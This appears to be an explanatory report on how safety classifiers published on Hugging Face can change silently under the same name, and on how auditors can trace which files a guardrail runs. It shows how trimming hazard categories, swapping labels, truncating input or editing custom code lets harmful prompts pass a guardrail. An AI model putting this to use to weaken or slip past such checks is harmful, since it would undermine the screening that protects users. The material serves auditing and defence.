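# Silent revisions of safety models on public hubs and the auditability of deployed guardrails

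## What safety models, model hubs and guardrail audits are

A safety model is a model trained to judge whether a prompt or an answer is harmful or is an attack on another model. Many services built on large language models use one, usually smaller than the main model, to check what users type and what the main model answers. Meta, Google, NVIDIA, OpenAI and others publish safety models that anyone who accepts the licence can download and run. The company Hugging Face runs the largest public site for such downloads and says it hosts over two million models of all kinds. A publisher can later replace a model's files and keep its name, so an evaluation of the old files may describe a different safety model from the one that new users download.

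A guardrail is the whole component that screens messages in a service, and the safety model is one part of it. The other parts are the template that wraps each message, the threshold (the score above which the service treats a message as harmful), the surrounding code, and the action that follows a verdict. A change to any of these parts can change which messages get through.

### One request, from prompt to action

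When Meta released its safety model Llama Guard 4, Hugging Face (2025) published a worked example. A user types "how do I make a bomb?" The service's code inserts the question into a longer text that lists 14 numbered hazards, such as S1 for violent crimes and S5 for defamation. Llama Guard 4 then generates two lines, "unsafe" and "S9", the label for indiscriminate weapons, and the service drops the message without sending it to the chatbot. The same check can run on the chatbot's answers before a user sees them.

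The verdict blocks a message only if the surrounding code acts on it. Mozilla.ai, Mozilla's AI company, maintains any-guardrail, a library that lets a service call many safety models in the same way. For Meta's models, the library marks a message invalid if the generated text contains the word "unsafe" and valid otherwise, according to its documentation page *Llama Guard*. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, needs a different rule because it has a third verdict, "controversial". A setting in the library determines whether controversial messages pass, according to the page *Qwen3 Guard*. Two services could therefore run identical Qwen3Guard files and treat the same message differently.

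The template matters just as much. In a second run of the bomb question, Hugging Face left violent crimes (S1), non-violent crimes (S2) and indiscriminate weapons (S9) off the list of hazards given with the question. Llama Guard 4 then returned "safe", although its weights, the learned numbers that make up most of the download, had not changed.

### The main families

Most of the well-known safety models, including Meta's Llama Guard family, check for harmful content. Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, has 12 billion parameters (also called weights) and handles images as well as text. Meta's Prompt Guard family checks for jailbreaks and prompt injections instead. Jailbreaks are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules, while prompt injections are instructions hidden in material that the model processes. The current version of Prompt Guard comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22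 million parameters, and labels a text "benign" or "malicious", according to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*. Meta's documentation still lists both families and names no successor to either version.

Older versions stay in use, sometimes for good reason. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 safety models on English and Chinese material. It scored them by F1, which is out of 100 and is high only when a model both catches harmful content and leaves harmless content alone. On prompts, Llama Guard 4 scored 66.52 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 scored 73.14, with the widest gap on Chinese. Hugging Face's figures at release, however, put Llama Guard 4 eight points ahead of its predecessor in English. A reference to "Llama Guard" without a version therefore tells the reader of a paper or audit rather little.

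Google's *ShieldGemma* lists two generations of the company's safety models: ShieldGemma 1, for text, with 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters, and ShieldGemma 2, for images, with 4 billion. The text models cover four kinds of harm: sexually explicit material, dangerous content, hate and harassment. Google's *Model Page* says to format the prompt in a specific pattern that includes the policies.

NVIDIA has changed names and base models more often. It published its first guards in 2024 under the name Aegis, as add-ons to Meta's original Llama Guard, and later switched to the name Nemotron. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) builds on Meta's Llama 3.1. *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* (2026), released that March, accepts an image alongside the text. The newest is Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which NVIDIA built on Google's Gemma 3. It gives separate verdicts on the user's message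 and the answer, and on request it adds a category such as "Criminal Planning/Confessions".

Qwen (2025) released Qwen3Guard in September 2025. It remains one of the stronger open families, with the 8-billion-parameter version scoring 88.43 on prompts in the test by Wu and colleagues. One version judges a whole message, and another checks an answer piece by piece as the chatbot produces it.

With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in sizes of 20 and 120 billion parameters, the developer writes a policy and supplies it with each message. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that traditional safety models are not given the policy directly. They infer it from thousands of labelled examples and must be retrained for a new policy. OpenAI concedes that gpt-oss-safeguard takes more time and computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples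 can still be more accurate.

Newer releases apply the same idea in much smaller models. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that takes the policy as a yes-or-no question and returns a score. Musubi's PolicyLM has 1.7 billion parameters and scores several categories at once, fast enough for live chat. It joined a collection run by the non-profit ROOST in October 2026. In *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) warn that "models and their behavior change fast". The verdicts of models of this type depend partly on a policy text that the service writes and stores itself, so someone who checks only the downloaded files will miss it.

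### Hubs, repositories and their records

A model hub is a public site that hosts model files in repositories. On Hugging Face, a repository is a folder tracked by Git, the system programmers use to record successive versions of source code. Its full name consists of the owner and repository names, as in meta-llama/Llama-Guard-4-12B. Both names are needed because copies can share a repository name. For example, a copy of Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 Model Card* is at project-free-llama/Llama-Guard-4-12B, which belongs to a different account and has its own history. Hugging Face's *Next Steps* notes that the hub's button for duplicating a model combines all earlier history into a single entry, so a copy made that way doesn't show how the original developed.

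A few more terms recur in any discussion of changed files:

- **Hash:** a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. If any byte changes, so does the hash.
- **Commit:** one recorded state of a repository. Git identifies each commit by a hash of 40 characters, which web pages often shorten. Google's *ShieldGemma 2 model card*, for instance, appears on the hub beside commit ba58dcf and the message "Update release version and fix model class".
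- **Branch:** a named line of commits. The name points to the newest commit on the line, so its meaning moves whenever someone adds one. The default branch is "main".
- **Tag:** a label that someone attaches to a particular commit, such as "v1.0".
- **Revision:** the state of a repository that a download asks for, given as a branch, a tag or a commit. Code that asks for none gets the latest state of main, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*.

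The weights take up nearly all the space in the repository, but other files also affect what a user gets or believes. One of these is the model card, which is the README page. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* recommends that it cover the model's purpose, training, test results and limits. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* calls cards "not a requirement", but advises authors to state the decision threshold behind any results they report.

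The chat template is the text pattern that wraps a message before the model reads it. It adds markers that show where a message starts and who sent it. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a model can perform "drastically worse" with the wrong markers. In a safety model, the template often also contains the list of harm categories, as in the Llama Guard example. NVIDIA keeps the template of Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety in a separate file, so editing that file can change the model's verdicts without changing its weights.

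An adapter is a small set of trained weights that works only when added to a separate base model. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* gives an example with two files, the larger 6.3 megabytes. Someone who uses an adapter depends on two repositories, and either can change. NVIDIA avoided this with Nemotron 3.5 by merging the trained adapter into the base model, so users download one complete set of weights.

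### What counts as a silent revision

A silent revision is a change to a model's files that leaves the model's name the same and isn't announced in a version number, change log or notice. The commit history normally still shows the change, often with a short message from whoever made it, but users have to open the history to see it.

A new model under a new name is not a silent revision, however different its behaviour. Meta describes Prompt Guard 2 as a drop-in replacement for the first Prompt Guard and urges developers to migrate. The new version drops the old "injection" label, so code that checks for that label will never receive it. But a deployment switches to Prompt Guard 2 only if someone changes the model name in the code. The hub also has a "new_version" field, which publishers can use to link an old model's page to its successor.

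In a documented update, the publisher changes a model's files under the same name and reports the change, perhaps with a new version number or a dated note on the model card. Users can still miss the note, but an auditor can find it later and work out which evaluations came before the update.

A silent revision is an unannounced change by someone entitled to make it, and the term implies no bad motive. Most publishers who fix a configuration file without a notice probably think of it as housekeeping. In a malicious replacement, an attacker substitutes files meant to do damage, for example after taking over a publisher's account. Neither kind of change is announced, so a user who notices only that a hash has changed cannot yet tell an honest correction from an attack.

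The definition also covers changes regardless of their effect, from a corrected typo in a README to a new set of weights. Showing that files changed does not establish that the guardrail's decisions changed, and showing that anyone came to harm requires further evidence. The chatbot may still refuse a harmful prompt that gets past the guardrail, because developers train chatbots to refuse many such requests. For this reason, OpenAI describes its own safety classifiers as one layer among several.

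### The auditor's four questions

A guardrail audit checks whether the screening in a service does what its operator claims. Pakzad and Nissani (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, argue that guardrails need the same scrutiny as the models they protect, and in some areas there is still very little to go on. Platforms that search for previously unknown images of child sexual abuse have relied on a few opaque classifiers, write Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. They call it a rare move that OpenAI published evaluation details for its new one in November 2026. But a published evaluation helps an auditor only if it applies to the guardrail in use. That comes down to four questions:

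1. Which files did the evaluators test?
2. Which files does the service run?
3. Are they the same?
4. If they differ, does the difference change any decisions?

Even the first question can be hard to answer. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page reports an F1 of 0.84 on a set of moderation examples from OpenAI. It records the version of the testing software, but it marks the revision of the test data as "unspecified" and gives no commit for the safety model. The page covers two models, of 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the results table does not show which one produced the scores. This documentation is careful by the standards of the field, but an auditor still cannot tell from it exactly which model was tested. On the card for Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, NVIDIA's sample code downloads from a repository with a different name, Nemotron-Content-Safety-VL-v4. Both names may well lead to the same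 files, but only comparing hashes would confirm it.

The question about the live service is usually harder for an outsider, who can send messages and see the results but cannot inspect the files on disk. Comparing the two sets of files is easy for someone who has both, provided the comparison includes the template, the configuration and any adapter as well as the main weights. Testing whether a difference matters means running both versions on the same messages and counting the verdicts that change. The size of the edit is a poor guide, since rewriting a README changes no verdicts, while removing three category codes changed the verdict on a question about bombs from "unsafe" to "safe".

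A guardrail can make two kinds of error. Wu and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of safe content that a model classifies as unsafe, and the false negative rate as the share of unsafe content that it classifies as safe. A revision can raise either rate, or lower one while raising the other.

Both kinds of error are hard to notice. An ordinary program that breaks often crashes or produces visible nonsense, but a safety model that has started to miss questions about weapons returns "safe", as it does for most ordinary traffic. If it has started to block harmless questions, the user gets a refusal and may well assume that the question broke some rule. New errors are also hard to distinguish from the model's usual ones. In the release figures from Hugging Face, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful English content and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless content. Since about three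 in ten harmful items already get through, someone reading the logs will not notice a few more. Detecting the change requires counting errors over many messages whose correct labels are known.

The surrounding code can make this worse. If a faulty template caused Llama Guard to produce gibberish, Mozilla.ai's library would let every message pass, because it treats any Llama Guard output without the word "unsafe" as valid. With Qwen3Guard, the same fault would block every message, because the library blocks a message when it cannot find a verdict. The operator would hear about the blocked messages within minutes, but the Llama Guard failure could go on for months.

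## How a model name turns into files, and how the files can change

An auditor who wants to know which files an evaluation covered usually starts from a model name, such as meta-llama/Llama-Guard-4-12B. Each time someone downloads the model, software looks up the files that the name refers to at that moment, usually without showing the user which files it found.

### One download, step by step

Suppose a service loads Llama Guard 4 on a new machine and its code gives only the name. Hugging Face's Python library has a function, snapshot_download, that fetches a whole repository. According to Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub._snapshot_download*, it works like this:

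1. The function fills in the missing revision with the default, "main".
2. It sends the name and the revision to the hub. The hub replies with the hash of the newest commit on main and a list of the files in that commit.
3. It requests each file on the list, using the commit hash and no longer the word "main".
4. For a small file, such as the configuration, the hub sends the copy in the Git repository. For a large one, the repository contains only a pointer file, and the hub fetches the data from separate storage.
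5. The function saves everything in a cache on the local disk, in a folder named after the commit.

Pointer files exist because Git handles large files badly. Hugging Face's *Xet* explains that copying a Git repository also copies every past version of every file, which for model weights can mean gigabytes of unneeded data. A pointer file replaces the large file with three lines of text that include its 64-character SHA-256 hash and its size in bytes. Xet, Hugging Face's newer storage system, splits files into chunks and avoids storing the same chunk twice. It still registers the SHA-256 hash of the whole file, according to Hugging Face's *Upload files to the Hub*.

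The pointer file also ties the weights to the commit. Changing one byte of the weights changes their SHA-256 hash, which changes the pointer file and so the commit hash. A commit hash therefore identifies one exact set of weights. But different commits can contain the same weights, because any edit to the repository produces a new commit. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes two commits of EsperBERTo-small, a small language model, that have different README files but the same 321-megabyte weight file. An auditor who finds two different commit hashes has to compare the file hashes before concluding that the weights differ.

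The library's maintainer notes in a forum thread, *How to sync to the latest version with `snapshot_download`, old files removed*, that the main download functions use ordinary web requests instead of Git. So a user downloads one state of the repository without its history, and has to visit the hub to see earlier states.

The cache preserves some of this information locally. It has a folder for each commit the machine has downloaded, and a small text file for each branch or tag, containing the commit it last pointed to. In the example in Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, main first points to commit aaaaaa. After the publisher adds commit bbbbbb, the next download of main changes the text file to bbbbbb, and the cache keeps the files from both commits. The same guide includes a listing from one user's machine with two revisions of the language model bert-base-cased, one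 from two years earlier and one from three days earlier, with main pointing to the newer one. An auditor can use a cache like this to see which revisions a server has had, but not which one it was using on a particular day.

### The revision requested and the commit received

A log entry such as "loaded Llama-Guard-4-12B, revision main" records the model and revision requested, but not which commit was loaded. Two servers can run identical code and write identical log entries but hold different files because one started before an update and the other after it. An outage can have the same effect. If snapshot_download can't reach the hub, it looks up the commit that main pointed to last time and returns that commit's folder from the cache, without checking that the folder is complete.

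A model can load as a mixture of two commits. Many programs use from_pretrained, the standard loading function in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Its revision setting defaults to main, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. A forum discussion, *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, describes how the function loads a model. The function first fetches the configuration file and records which commit it came from. It then searches the cache for the weights from that commit. If they aren't there, it requests main from the hub again. If the publisher has updated main between the two requests, the program loads the old configuration with the new weights.

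The tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model processes, usually loads in a separate call that looks up main again. The gaps between these requests are short and publishers don't update safety models every day, so a service probably rarely mixes files from different commits. When it does, it runs a combination that exists in no commit and that nobody has tested. Loading fails with an error if the two versions have different shapes, but succeeds if they differ only in a label or a template.

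snapshot_download avoids this because it looks up main once and requests every file at the same commit. It can still download a repository that is halfway through an update. When a publisher uploads a folder with many files, Hugging Face's library splits the upload into several commits and adds "(part 2)", "(part 3)" and so on to the commit messages. Most safety models have few enough files to fit into one commit. But a publisher who uploads new weights and then a new template with separate commands also creates two commits, and anyone who downloads between them gets the new weights with the old template.

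Bugs can also cause software to ignore the revision a caller requests. *Fix AutoProcessor.from_pretrained silently dropping hub kwargs* (He and Vallez) repaired one such bug in the part of Transformers that loads a model's processor. The processor prepares text and images for the model, so the bug matters for safety models that accept both. The faulty code discarded several of the caller's settings, including the revision, before it looked for files on the hub, so that lookup used the default revision even when the caller had asked for a particular commit.

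ydshieh's *Fix cached_files silently returning stale file on read-only filesystem (EROFS)* describes the opposite fault, which affected servers whose cache is on a read-only disk. The library contacted the hub, found a newer commit, failed to save the new files and returned the old ones without an error. An operator who checked the hub that day to identify the version in use would have named the wrong commit. The fixes for both faults help only services that have installed the newer library, so an auditor also needs to know the library's version.

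### Reading a changed pointer file

When a publisher replaces the weights, the only visible trace in Git is usually an edit to the pointer file. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* prints a real example. On 28 April 2024, someone made a commit with the message "Update LayerNorm tensor names to weight and bias". A tensor is a named block of weights, and LayerNorm is a kind of layer that rescales numbers as they pass through the network. The pointer file for model.safetensors, the weight file, changed as follows (with the hashes shortened here):

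```
- oid sha256:68d45e...
+ oid sha256:0bb7a1...
  size 440449768
```

The minus line shows the old hash and the plus line shows the new one. The file size stayed at 440,449,768 bytes.

The new hash proves that the file changed. The diff lists both hashes, so anyone with a copy of model.safetensors can compute its hash and see which version they have. The old hash appears in the listing as early as 10 November 2022, in a proposal to add the file, more than 17 months before the new version.

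The unchanged size doesn't show whether the file was only renamed or replaced with a completely new model. A weight file is almost entirely fixed-length numbers, and this one has room for about 110 million of them at four bytes each. If a publisher retrained the same model from scratch, the new file would be practically the same size, even though nearly every number would be different.

The remaining evidence is the commit message, which is whatever the committer chose to type. According to Hugging Face's *HfApi Client*, the company's Python library rejects an empty message. The library cannot compare the message with the change, so someone could upload new weights with a message about tensor names, through haste or bad faith. There is no particular reason to doubt this message, since it is specific and renaming tensors is ordinary maintenance.

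Even a revision that only renames tensors can affect a model's behaviour. Loading software uses the names to put each tensor in its place. If an older version of the software doesn't recognise the new names, it may fill the affected layers with default values, print a warning and continue. The model would then run without part of its training.

The search command that produced this diff covers every branch, including proposals that the owner may never have accepted, so the diff doesn't establish that users of the main branch ever received the new file. The command also prints only the files in which the hash appears, so it wouldn't show a configuration edit made in the same commit.

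Someone with both weight files could quickly check whether the weights changed by comparing the numbers under the old and new names. If they all match, the message was accurate. This check is possible only while the hub, or someone else, still has the old file.

### Files that can change a verdict without new weights

Git shows edits to small text files line by line, which makes them easier to read, but they can change a safety model's decisions just as much.

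The tokenizer files contain a numbered vocabulary. The model learned what each number means during training, so changing the numbering scrambles its input. Other edits are harder to notice. An edit can change whether the tokenizer converts text to lower case or removes the unusual characters that attackers often use to disguise requests. It can also change the maximum message length. If the new limit is 500 tokens, the model never receives a harmful instruction that comes after that point, and it labels the message "safe".

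The configuration file describes the network's design and, for a model that chooses among fixed labels, gives the labels their names. A two-label model, for example, produces a score for position 0 and a score for position 1, and the file names these positions "benign" and "malicious". Swapping the two names reverses every verdict. Changing "malicious" to "LABEL_1" can be as bad, because code that blocks messages labelled "malicious" will then block nothing. A safety model that writes out its verdict may also have a file of generation settings. If an edit to that file turns on random sampling, the same message can get "safe" one time and "unsafe" the next.

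Rewording the definition of a harm category in the chat template can change a verdict, just as leaving categories out did in the bomb example. Reordering the categories can also matter if the service's code acts on their numbers, because a rule that sends users to a suicide-prevention page for "S11" could then apply to a different harm.

Some repositories also include Python code, which Transformers runs if the user permits it. This code can do anything between receiving the text and returning the verdict, including applying a threshold, so editing one line can change which texts are judged safe. The code may be in a second repository with its own history. It also runs on the service's machine, so a malicious edit could do far more damage than a wrong verdict.

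Converted copies of a model can behave differently from the original. ONNX is a format that lets many kinds of software run the same model, and GGUF is the format used by llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. Converters often round the weights to save space. Rounding barely changes most scores, but it may lower a message's score from 0.51 to 0.49, which gets the message past a threshold of 0.5. A GGUF file also usually includes its own copy of the tokenizer and the chat template. If the publisher later corrects the template in the original repository, the GGUF copy keeps the mistake until someone converts the model again. A repository can also contain new weights beside an ONNX file made from the old ones, so two services on the same commit can run different models.

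An edit to the README can affect later guardrails indirectly, because developers often copy its sample code and recommended threshold into their services.

### How history disappears

By default, the hub keeps everything. A new upload replaces a file on main, and the earlier version remains in the earlier commit. In the forum thread *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?*, a reply that appears to come from Hugging Face's staff describes repositories as "meant to version data and keep the history". (LFS, or Large File Storage, is the older system for the data behind pointer files.)

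Owners can delete a model's version history, and they may do so simply to free up space. A model with 12 billion parameters takes up about 24 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a complete new version can add another 24. Hugging Face charges $10 to $12 per terabyte per month for extra public storage and documents several ways to free up space. A missing history is poor evidence that the publisher had something to hide.

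Tags are the easiest part of the record to change. Hugging Face's release notes, *pypi huggingface-hub 0.11.0*, list new commands for creating and deleting them. The library normally won't create a tag that already exists, so an owner who wants to move "v1.0" to another commit deletes the tag and recreates it there. Code that requests v1.0 then receives different files with no error. The old commit usually remains in the repository, but someone who recorded only "v1.0" can no longer tell which commit it pointed to. A machine that downloaded v1.0 earlier may still have the old commit's ID in its cache, until its next download of v1.0 overwrites it.

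An owner can also permanently delete individual large files. If the pointer files stay in the history, anyone who tries to check out the old revision gets an error, but an auditor can still read the deleted weights' hash and size, which are enough to recognise a copy found elsewhere. By default, the Python library's deletion command also rewrites the history to remove the pointer files. In Git, rewriting a commit changes its hash and the hashes of all the commits after it, so a service pinned to a later commit can break even if it never used the deleted file.

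A pull request is a proposal to change a repository, and the hub stores its commits under a separate reference, or "ref". After closing or merging a pull request, the owner can delete its ref, and then nobody can download those commits. Few services use a pull request directly, though some do to get a fix before the owner accepts it. Hugging Face notes that files the owner has removed from main can survive in the history behind a pull request, even if the pull request didn't add them. An old pull request may therefore give auditors the last public record of an earlier version of the model.

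The super_squash_history command, the most drastic short of deleting the repository, reduces all the commits on a branch to one that contains the current files. Hugging Face warns that the operation is irreversible and also deletes the earlier versions of large files. Afterwards, a safety model looks as if its publisher uploaded it once and never changed it. Users who download from main get the same files as before, so they notice nothing. Anyone who pinned an older commit has a hash that is no longer in the branch's history.

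How quickly the old files are deleted is less clear. Hugging Face expects the change to show up in an account's storage total within 36 hours, but in the forum thread *Large LFS usage despite super_squash_history*, a user reports that the total hadn't fallen after several days. A pin to a squashed commit might therefore keep working for a while and then fail. The command can't squash tags, and in ordinary Git a tag protects the commit it points to from deletion, so a tagged release might survive a squash of main. Relying on that would be unwise, given Hugging Face's warning about large files.

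Finally, an owner can delete the whole repository and create a new one with the same name. The staff reply in the forum thread suggests exactly this to someone who doesn't need old versions, and mentions that the history and the discussion pages go with it. Code that asks for the name and main continues to work with whatever the owner uploads next. (Someone other than the original owner may also be able to take over an abandoned name, which is a matter of software supply chains.)

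| What the owner does | What happens to an old pin | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Moves a tag | A pin to the tag gets other files with no error; a pin to the commit still works | The record of which commit the tag meant |
| Deletes a large file, keeps its pointer files | Fails when it needs the file | The contents, but not the hash or size |
| Deletes a large file and rewrites history | Fails, and pins to later commits can fail too | The contents, hash and size |
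| Deletes a pull-request ref | Fails if the pin was to that pull request | The proposed commits and any older history that only they preserved |
| Super-squashes main | A pin to an earlier commit fails once the hub discards it | Earlier versions, dates and messages |
| Deletes and recreates the repository | A pin to a commit fails; a request for main gets the new files | The whole history and the discussions |

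For a running service, a visible failure is the better outcome. When a revision no longer exists, Hugging Face's library stops with an error named RevisionNotFoundError. It treats this differently from an outage, so snapshot_download raises the error even if the old files are still in the cache. A server that doesn't contact the hub can go on using its cached copy for years, and its operator may learn that the commit has gone only when they set up a second machine. The quickest repair at that point is to replace the missing hash with "main", which installs the very changes that the pin was there to keep out. [A pin protects a service properly only if its operator also keeps a copy of the files.]

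Services that never pinned a revision get no error from most of these operations. Their guardrails keep working, and the loss becomes apparent only when an auditor tries to find out which files the model's name pointed to on the day of an evaluation.

### Storage without a commit history

Other model hubs give an auditor less information. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, has a model library in which a tag selects a packaged version. Its *Llama Guard 3* has two tags, 1b and 8b, with 8b as the default. These tags give the model's size in billions of parameters, but no release number or date. Ollama's "pull" command also updates models already on the disk, so the same tag can refer to different files over time. A paper that reports results for "llama-guard3:8b" therefore does not identify the exact files used.

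Hugging Face now also offers buckets, which store files without Git. A bucket has no commits, so a model name can't resolve to a commit and an operator can't pin a commit hash. Hugging Face warns that if an error interrupts a batch of changes to a bucket, some files may have changed and others not. An operator who loads a safety model from a bucket has to record every file's hash when downloading it, because there is no commit history to recover the hashes from later.

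## What the revision histories of published safety models show

The commit history on Hugging Face is the main public evidence of whether a safety model's files changed between an evaluation and a later download. It needs careful reading because it mixes facts that Git enforces with text that the publisher may have written hastily.

### How to read a history

The best place to start is the page that lists a repository's files, which shows the message and age of the last commit that changed each file. If the weight file's last commit dates from 2023, the weights on main have not changed since then, even if later commits changed other files. A second page lists all the commits, newest first, and each commit has its own page showing the changed lines or pointer files.

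The order of the commits is reliable because each one contains the hash of its parent, the commit before it. For example, the page for Varshney's *Update model name and bibtex*, an edit to an NVIDIA safety model, lists its hash as ef1f9de and its parent as db1c750. Commit messages are much weaker evidence. People often type short ones such as "Update README.md", and if an uploader types nothing, Hugging Face's library fills in "Upload folder using huggingface_hub". A number such as "(#6)" after a message refers to a pull request. The hub numbers pull requests and discussions in a single sequence, so someone opened #6 after #5, although the owner may have accepted pull requests in a different order.

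Outside records can fill some of the gaps. The security company Protect AI scans public models for threats and lists the commit messages and authors of each repository. Its dates show when it scanned a commit, which can be months after the publisher made it, so they give only the latest possible date for the commit. Copies made by other users may also preserve files that the publisher has since replaced.

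For most of the safety models discussed here, the public evidence is limited to commit messages and dates. It doesn't include the hashes that would prove the files changed or the test results that would prove the models' verdicts changed.

### Aegis Defensive: three uploads with the same message

Aegis Defensive 1.0 is one of the adapters that NVIDIA published in 2024 for Meta's original Llama Guard. Protect AI's *Aegis-AI-Content-Safety-LlamaGuard-Defensive-1.0* lists 12 commits. From oldest to newest, they are:

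1. initial commit
2. Upload folder using huggingface_hub
3. Delete adapter_model.safetensors
4. Delete adapter_config.json
5. Upload folder using huggingface_hub
6. Create ReadMe (#3)
7. Delete adapter_config.json
8. Delete adapter_model.safetensors
9. Upload folder using huggingface_hub
10. Updated information about model training prompt (#5)
11. Fix to the prompt template (#6)
12. Add NeMo Curator section

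NVIDIA apparently uploaded the adapter three times and deleted it twice. The adapter files that users download today come from the third upload, which came after the first version of the model card.

The list doesn't show whether the three adapters differ. It has no file hashes, and deleting and re-uploading a file produces the same messages whether or not the new file is identical. The uploader may only have been correcting a folder or a line in adapter_config.json, without changing the weights.

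A more serious mistake is also possible, in which someone uploaded the wrong model and then replaced it, but there is no evidence that this happened. NVIDIA trained a sister model, Aegis Permissive, on the same data. Training examples labelled "needs caution" count as unsafe for Defensive and safe for Permissive, so a swap would change verdicts on borderline messages. It would not be visible in the commit message, and probably not in the file size either, since the two adapters are likely the same size. Comparing the hashes in the three pointer files would show whether the weights ever changed.

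Protect AI scanned the template fix on 19 October 2024, so NVIDIA had made it by then. Scan dates are a poor guide to the order of commits, though, since Protect AI scanned the initial commit more than three weeks later, on 12 November. Item #4 on the model's discussion page, NVIDIA's *Aegis-AI-Content-Safety-LlamaGuard-Defensive-1.0*, dates from about April 2024, and the two prompt changes have higher numbers, which suggests they came later. Hugging Face listed the model as "Updated Jun 28", apparently in 2024, and later as "Updated Jan 24", apparently in 2025. The January date fits the final commit, which concerns NVIDIA's data-filtering tool NeMo Curator. The template fix therefore probably dates from late June 2024, though it could be as late as October.

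That timing limits how many people the fix could have affected. Hugging Face showed 677 downloads next to the June date and about 135,000 next to the January date. If the fix dates from June, most downloads came after it. Early evaluators were the most exposed, and their papers may give only the model's name.

### What a change to a training prompt can involve

The commit titles for Aegis Defensive don't reveal what was wrong with its template, but a similar edit to Aegis Permissive gives some idea. A pull request by Shaonag, *Model training prompt template*, added the full prompt that NVIDIA had used for training and evaluation to the model card. The card already had sample code with a prompt for users to copy, and the two prompts number the harm categories differently:

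| Code | Training prompt | Sample code |
|---|---|---|
| O1 | Personal information and privacy | Violence |
| O8 | Profanity | Hate |
| O12 | Threat | Profanity |

A service that copied the sample code would correctly read "O8" as hate. If its developers later switched to the training prompt without updating their own list of codes, the service would record swearing as hate speech. The overall verdict could also change, because the model learned from one arrangement of the policy and would now judge messages with another. The pull request includes no test of whether the verdict changes.

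The same edit added a warning that NVIDIA had trained the model only to classify prompts, because its annotators had labelled whole conversations and not individual turns. This matters to anyone using Aegis Permissive to screen a chatbot's answers, but nothing in the pull request's title indicates it. The hub page for NVIDIA's *Aegis-AI-Content-Safety-LlamaGuard-Permissive-1.0* lists two closed items and a third still open. This pull request is the second of the three, so NVIDIA has closed it. That is consistent with NVIDIA accepting the change, although the hub also counts rejected pull requests as closed.

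Developers who use Aegis copy its prompt from the model card into their own code. The fix to the Defensive template was probably an edit to the card. If so, services that had already copied the faulty version would have kept it unless their developers went back to the card and copied the corrected one. Downloading the newest adapter would not have updated the prompt.

Other products depend on the model. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail* describes a guardrail for the company's video-generating models, with Aegis Defensive as the first of its four components. An auditor of that guardrail needs to know which adapter and prompt NVIDIA built into it, but can't tell either from the name "Aegis Defensive 1.0".

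### Llama Guard 3: many edits, mostly to the card

Most of the commits in the history of Meta's Llama Guard 3 are routine. Protect AI's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* lists 20 commits, 12 of them titled "Update README.md". Another adds a note saying which base model Llama Guard 3 came from, information that normally goes at the top of the README. Three more add a licence, a usage policy and a picture. The other four involve the model itself or the means of checking it.

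The first commit is the original upload of the folder. No later commit title mentions weights, so the weights probably haven't changed since. The titles don't prove this, because a commit called "Update README.md" can also include a weight file. An auditor could check by comparing the weight file's hash in the first commit with the current one.

The second, "Adding Llama Guard 3 chat template with new categories", matters more for verdicts because the template lists the harms the model checks for. The "new" categories are probably those that Llama Guard 2 lacked. For instance, Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* lists false claims about how and when to vote as category S13. This commit is the third of the 20 and comes before the usage policy and all the README edits. Publishers usually prepare a repository in private before a launch, so Meta may well have added the template before any outsider could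 download the model, in which case no deployed guardrail ran without it.

The third is "Update config.json", the sixteenth commit. The card had already been edited nine times, so the model was more likely to be public by then. It is unclear from the message whether the edit changed something harmless, such as a library version number, or affected how the model runs. Two evaluations of Llama Guard 3 from different months therefore probably used the same weights, but perhaps not the same configuration.

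The last of the four deleted a checksum file, Meta-Llama-Guard-3-8B-20240715180000.md5. Publishers provide such files so that users can verify their downloads. Auditors lost little from the deletion, because Hugging Face's pointer files record SHA-256 hashes, which are much stronger than MD5, the older type the deleted file used. Attackers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. The deleted file should also still be in the earlier commits.

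### Prompt Guard: a clue in the storage total

Hugging Face publishes a machine-readable record for each repository. The one for the first version of Meta's detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections, Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M*, showed the following in September 2026:

- **Created:** 21 July 2024
- **Last modified:** 12 November 2025
- **Downloads:** 4,494,080
- **Parameters:** 278,811,651, at four bytes each
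- **Storage used:** 2,248,784,909 bytes

Many systems evidently still request this model, which has 4.5 million downloads, even though Meta has told developers to replace it with Prompt Guard 2. A change to its files could therefore reach many of them. The download count is not a count of users, because one service can download the model every time it starts a new machine.

The "86M" in the name covers only the parameters in the core of the network. Most of the others are in a table that turns pieces of text in many languages into numbers. The weight file contains all 278.8 million parameters, so it should be about 1.115 GB, which is half the storage total.

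Niansuh's *Prompt-Guard-86M*, a copy of the repository from about July 2024, allows a more precise calculation. Besides the weights, it has only two files of significant size, a 16.3 MB tokenizer file and a 1.03 MB picture. Subtracting one set of weights, the tokenizer and the picture from Meta's total leaves about 1,116 MB. This is almost exactly the size of one weight file (1,115 MB), so the hub is probably storing a second file with the same number of parameters at the same precision.

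The current file list contains only one weight file, model.safetensors. The other could be in an earlier commit or in a pull request, and there are several ways it could have got there:

- Meta may have uploaded the weights in an older file format and then deleted them.
- Someone may have saved the same numbers again with a different header, the short description at the start of the file. The file's hash would change, but the model would behave exactly as before.
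- An outsider may have proposed a converted or retrained version that Meta never accepted.
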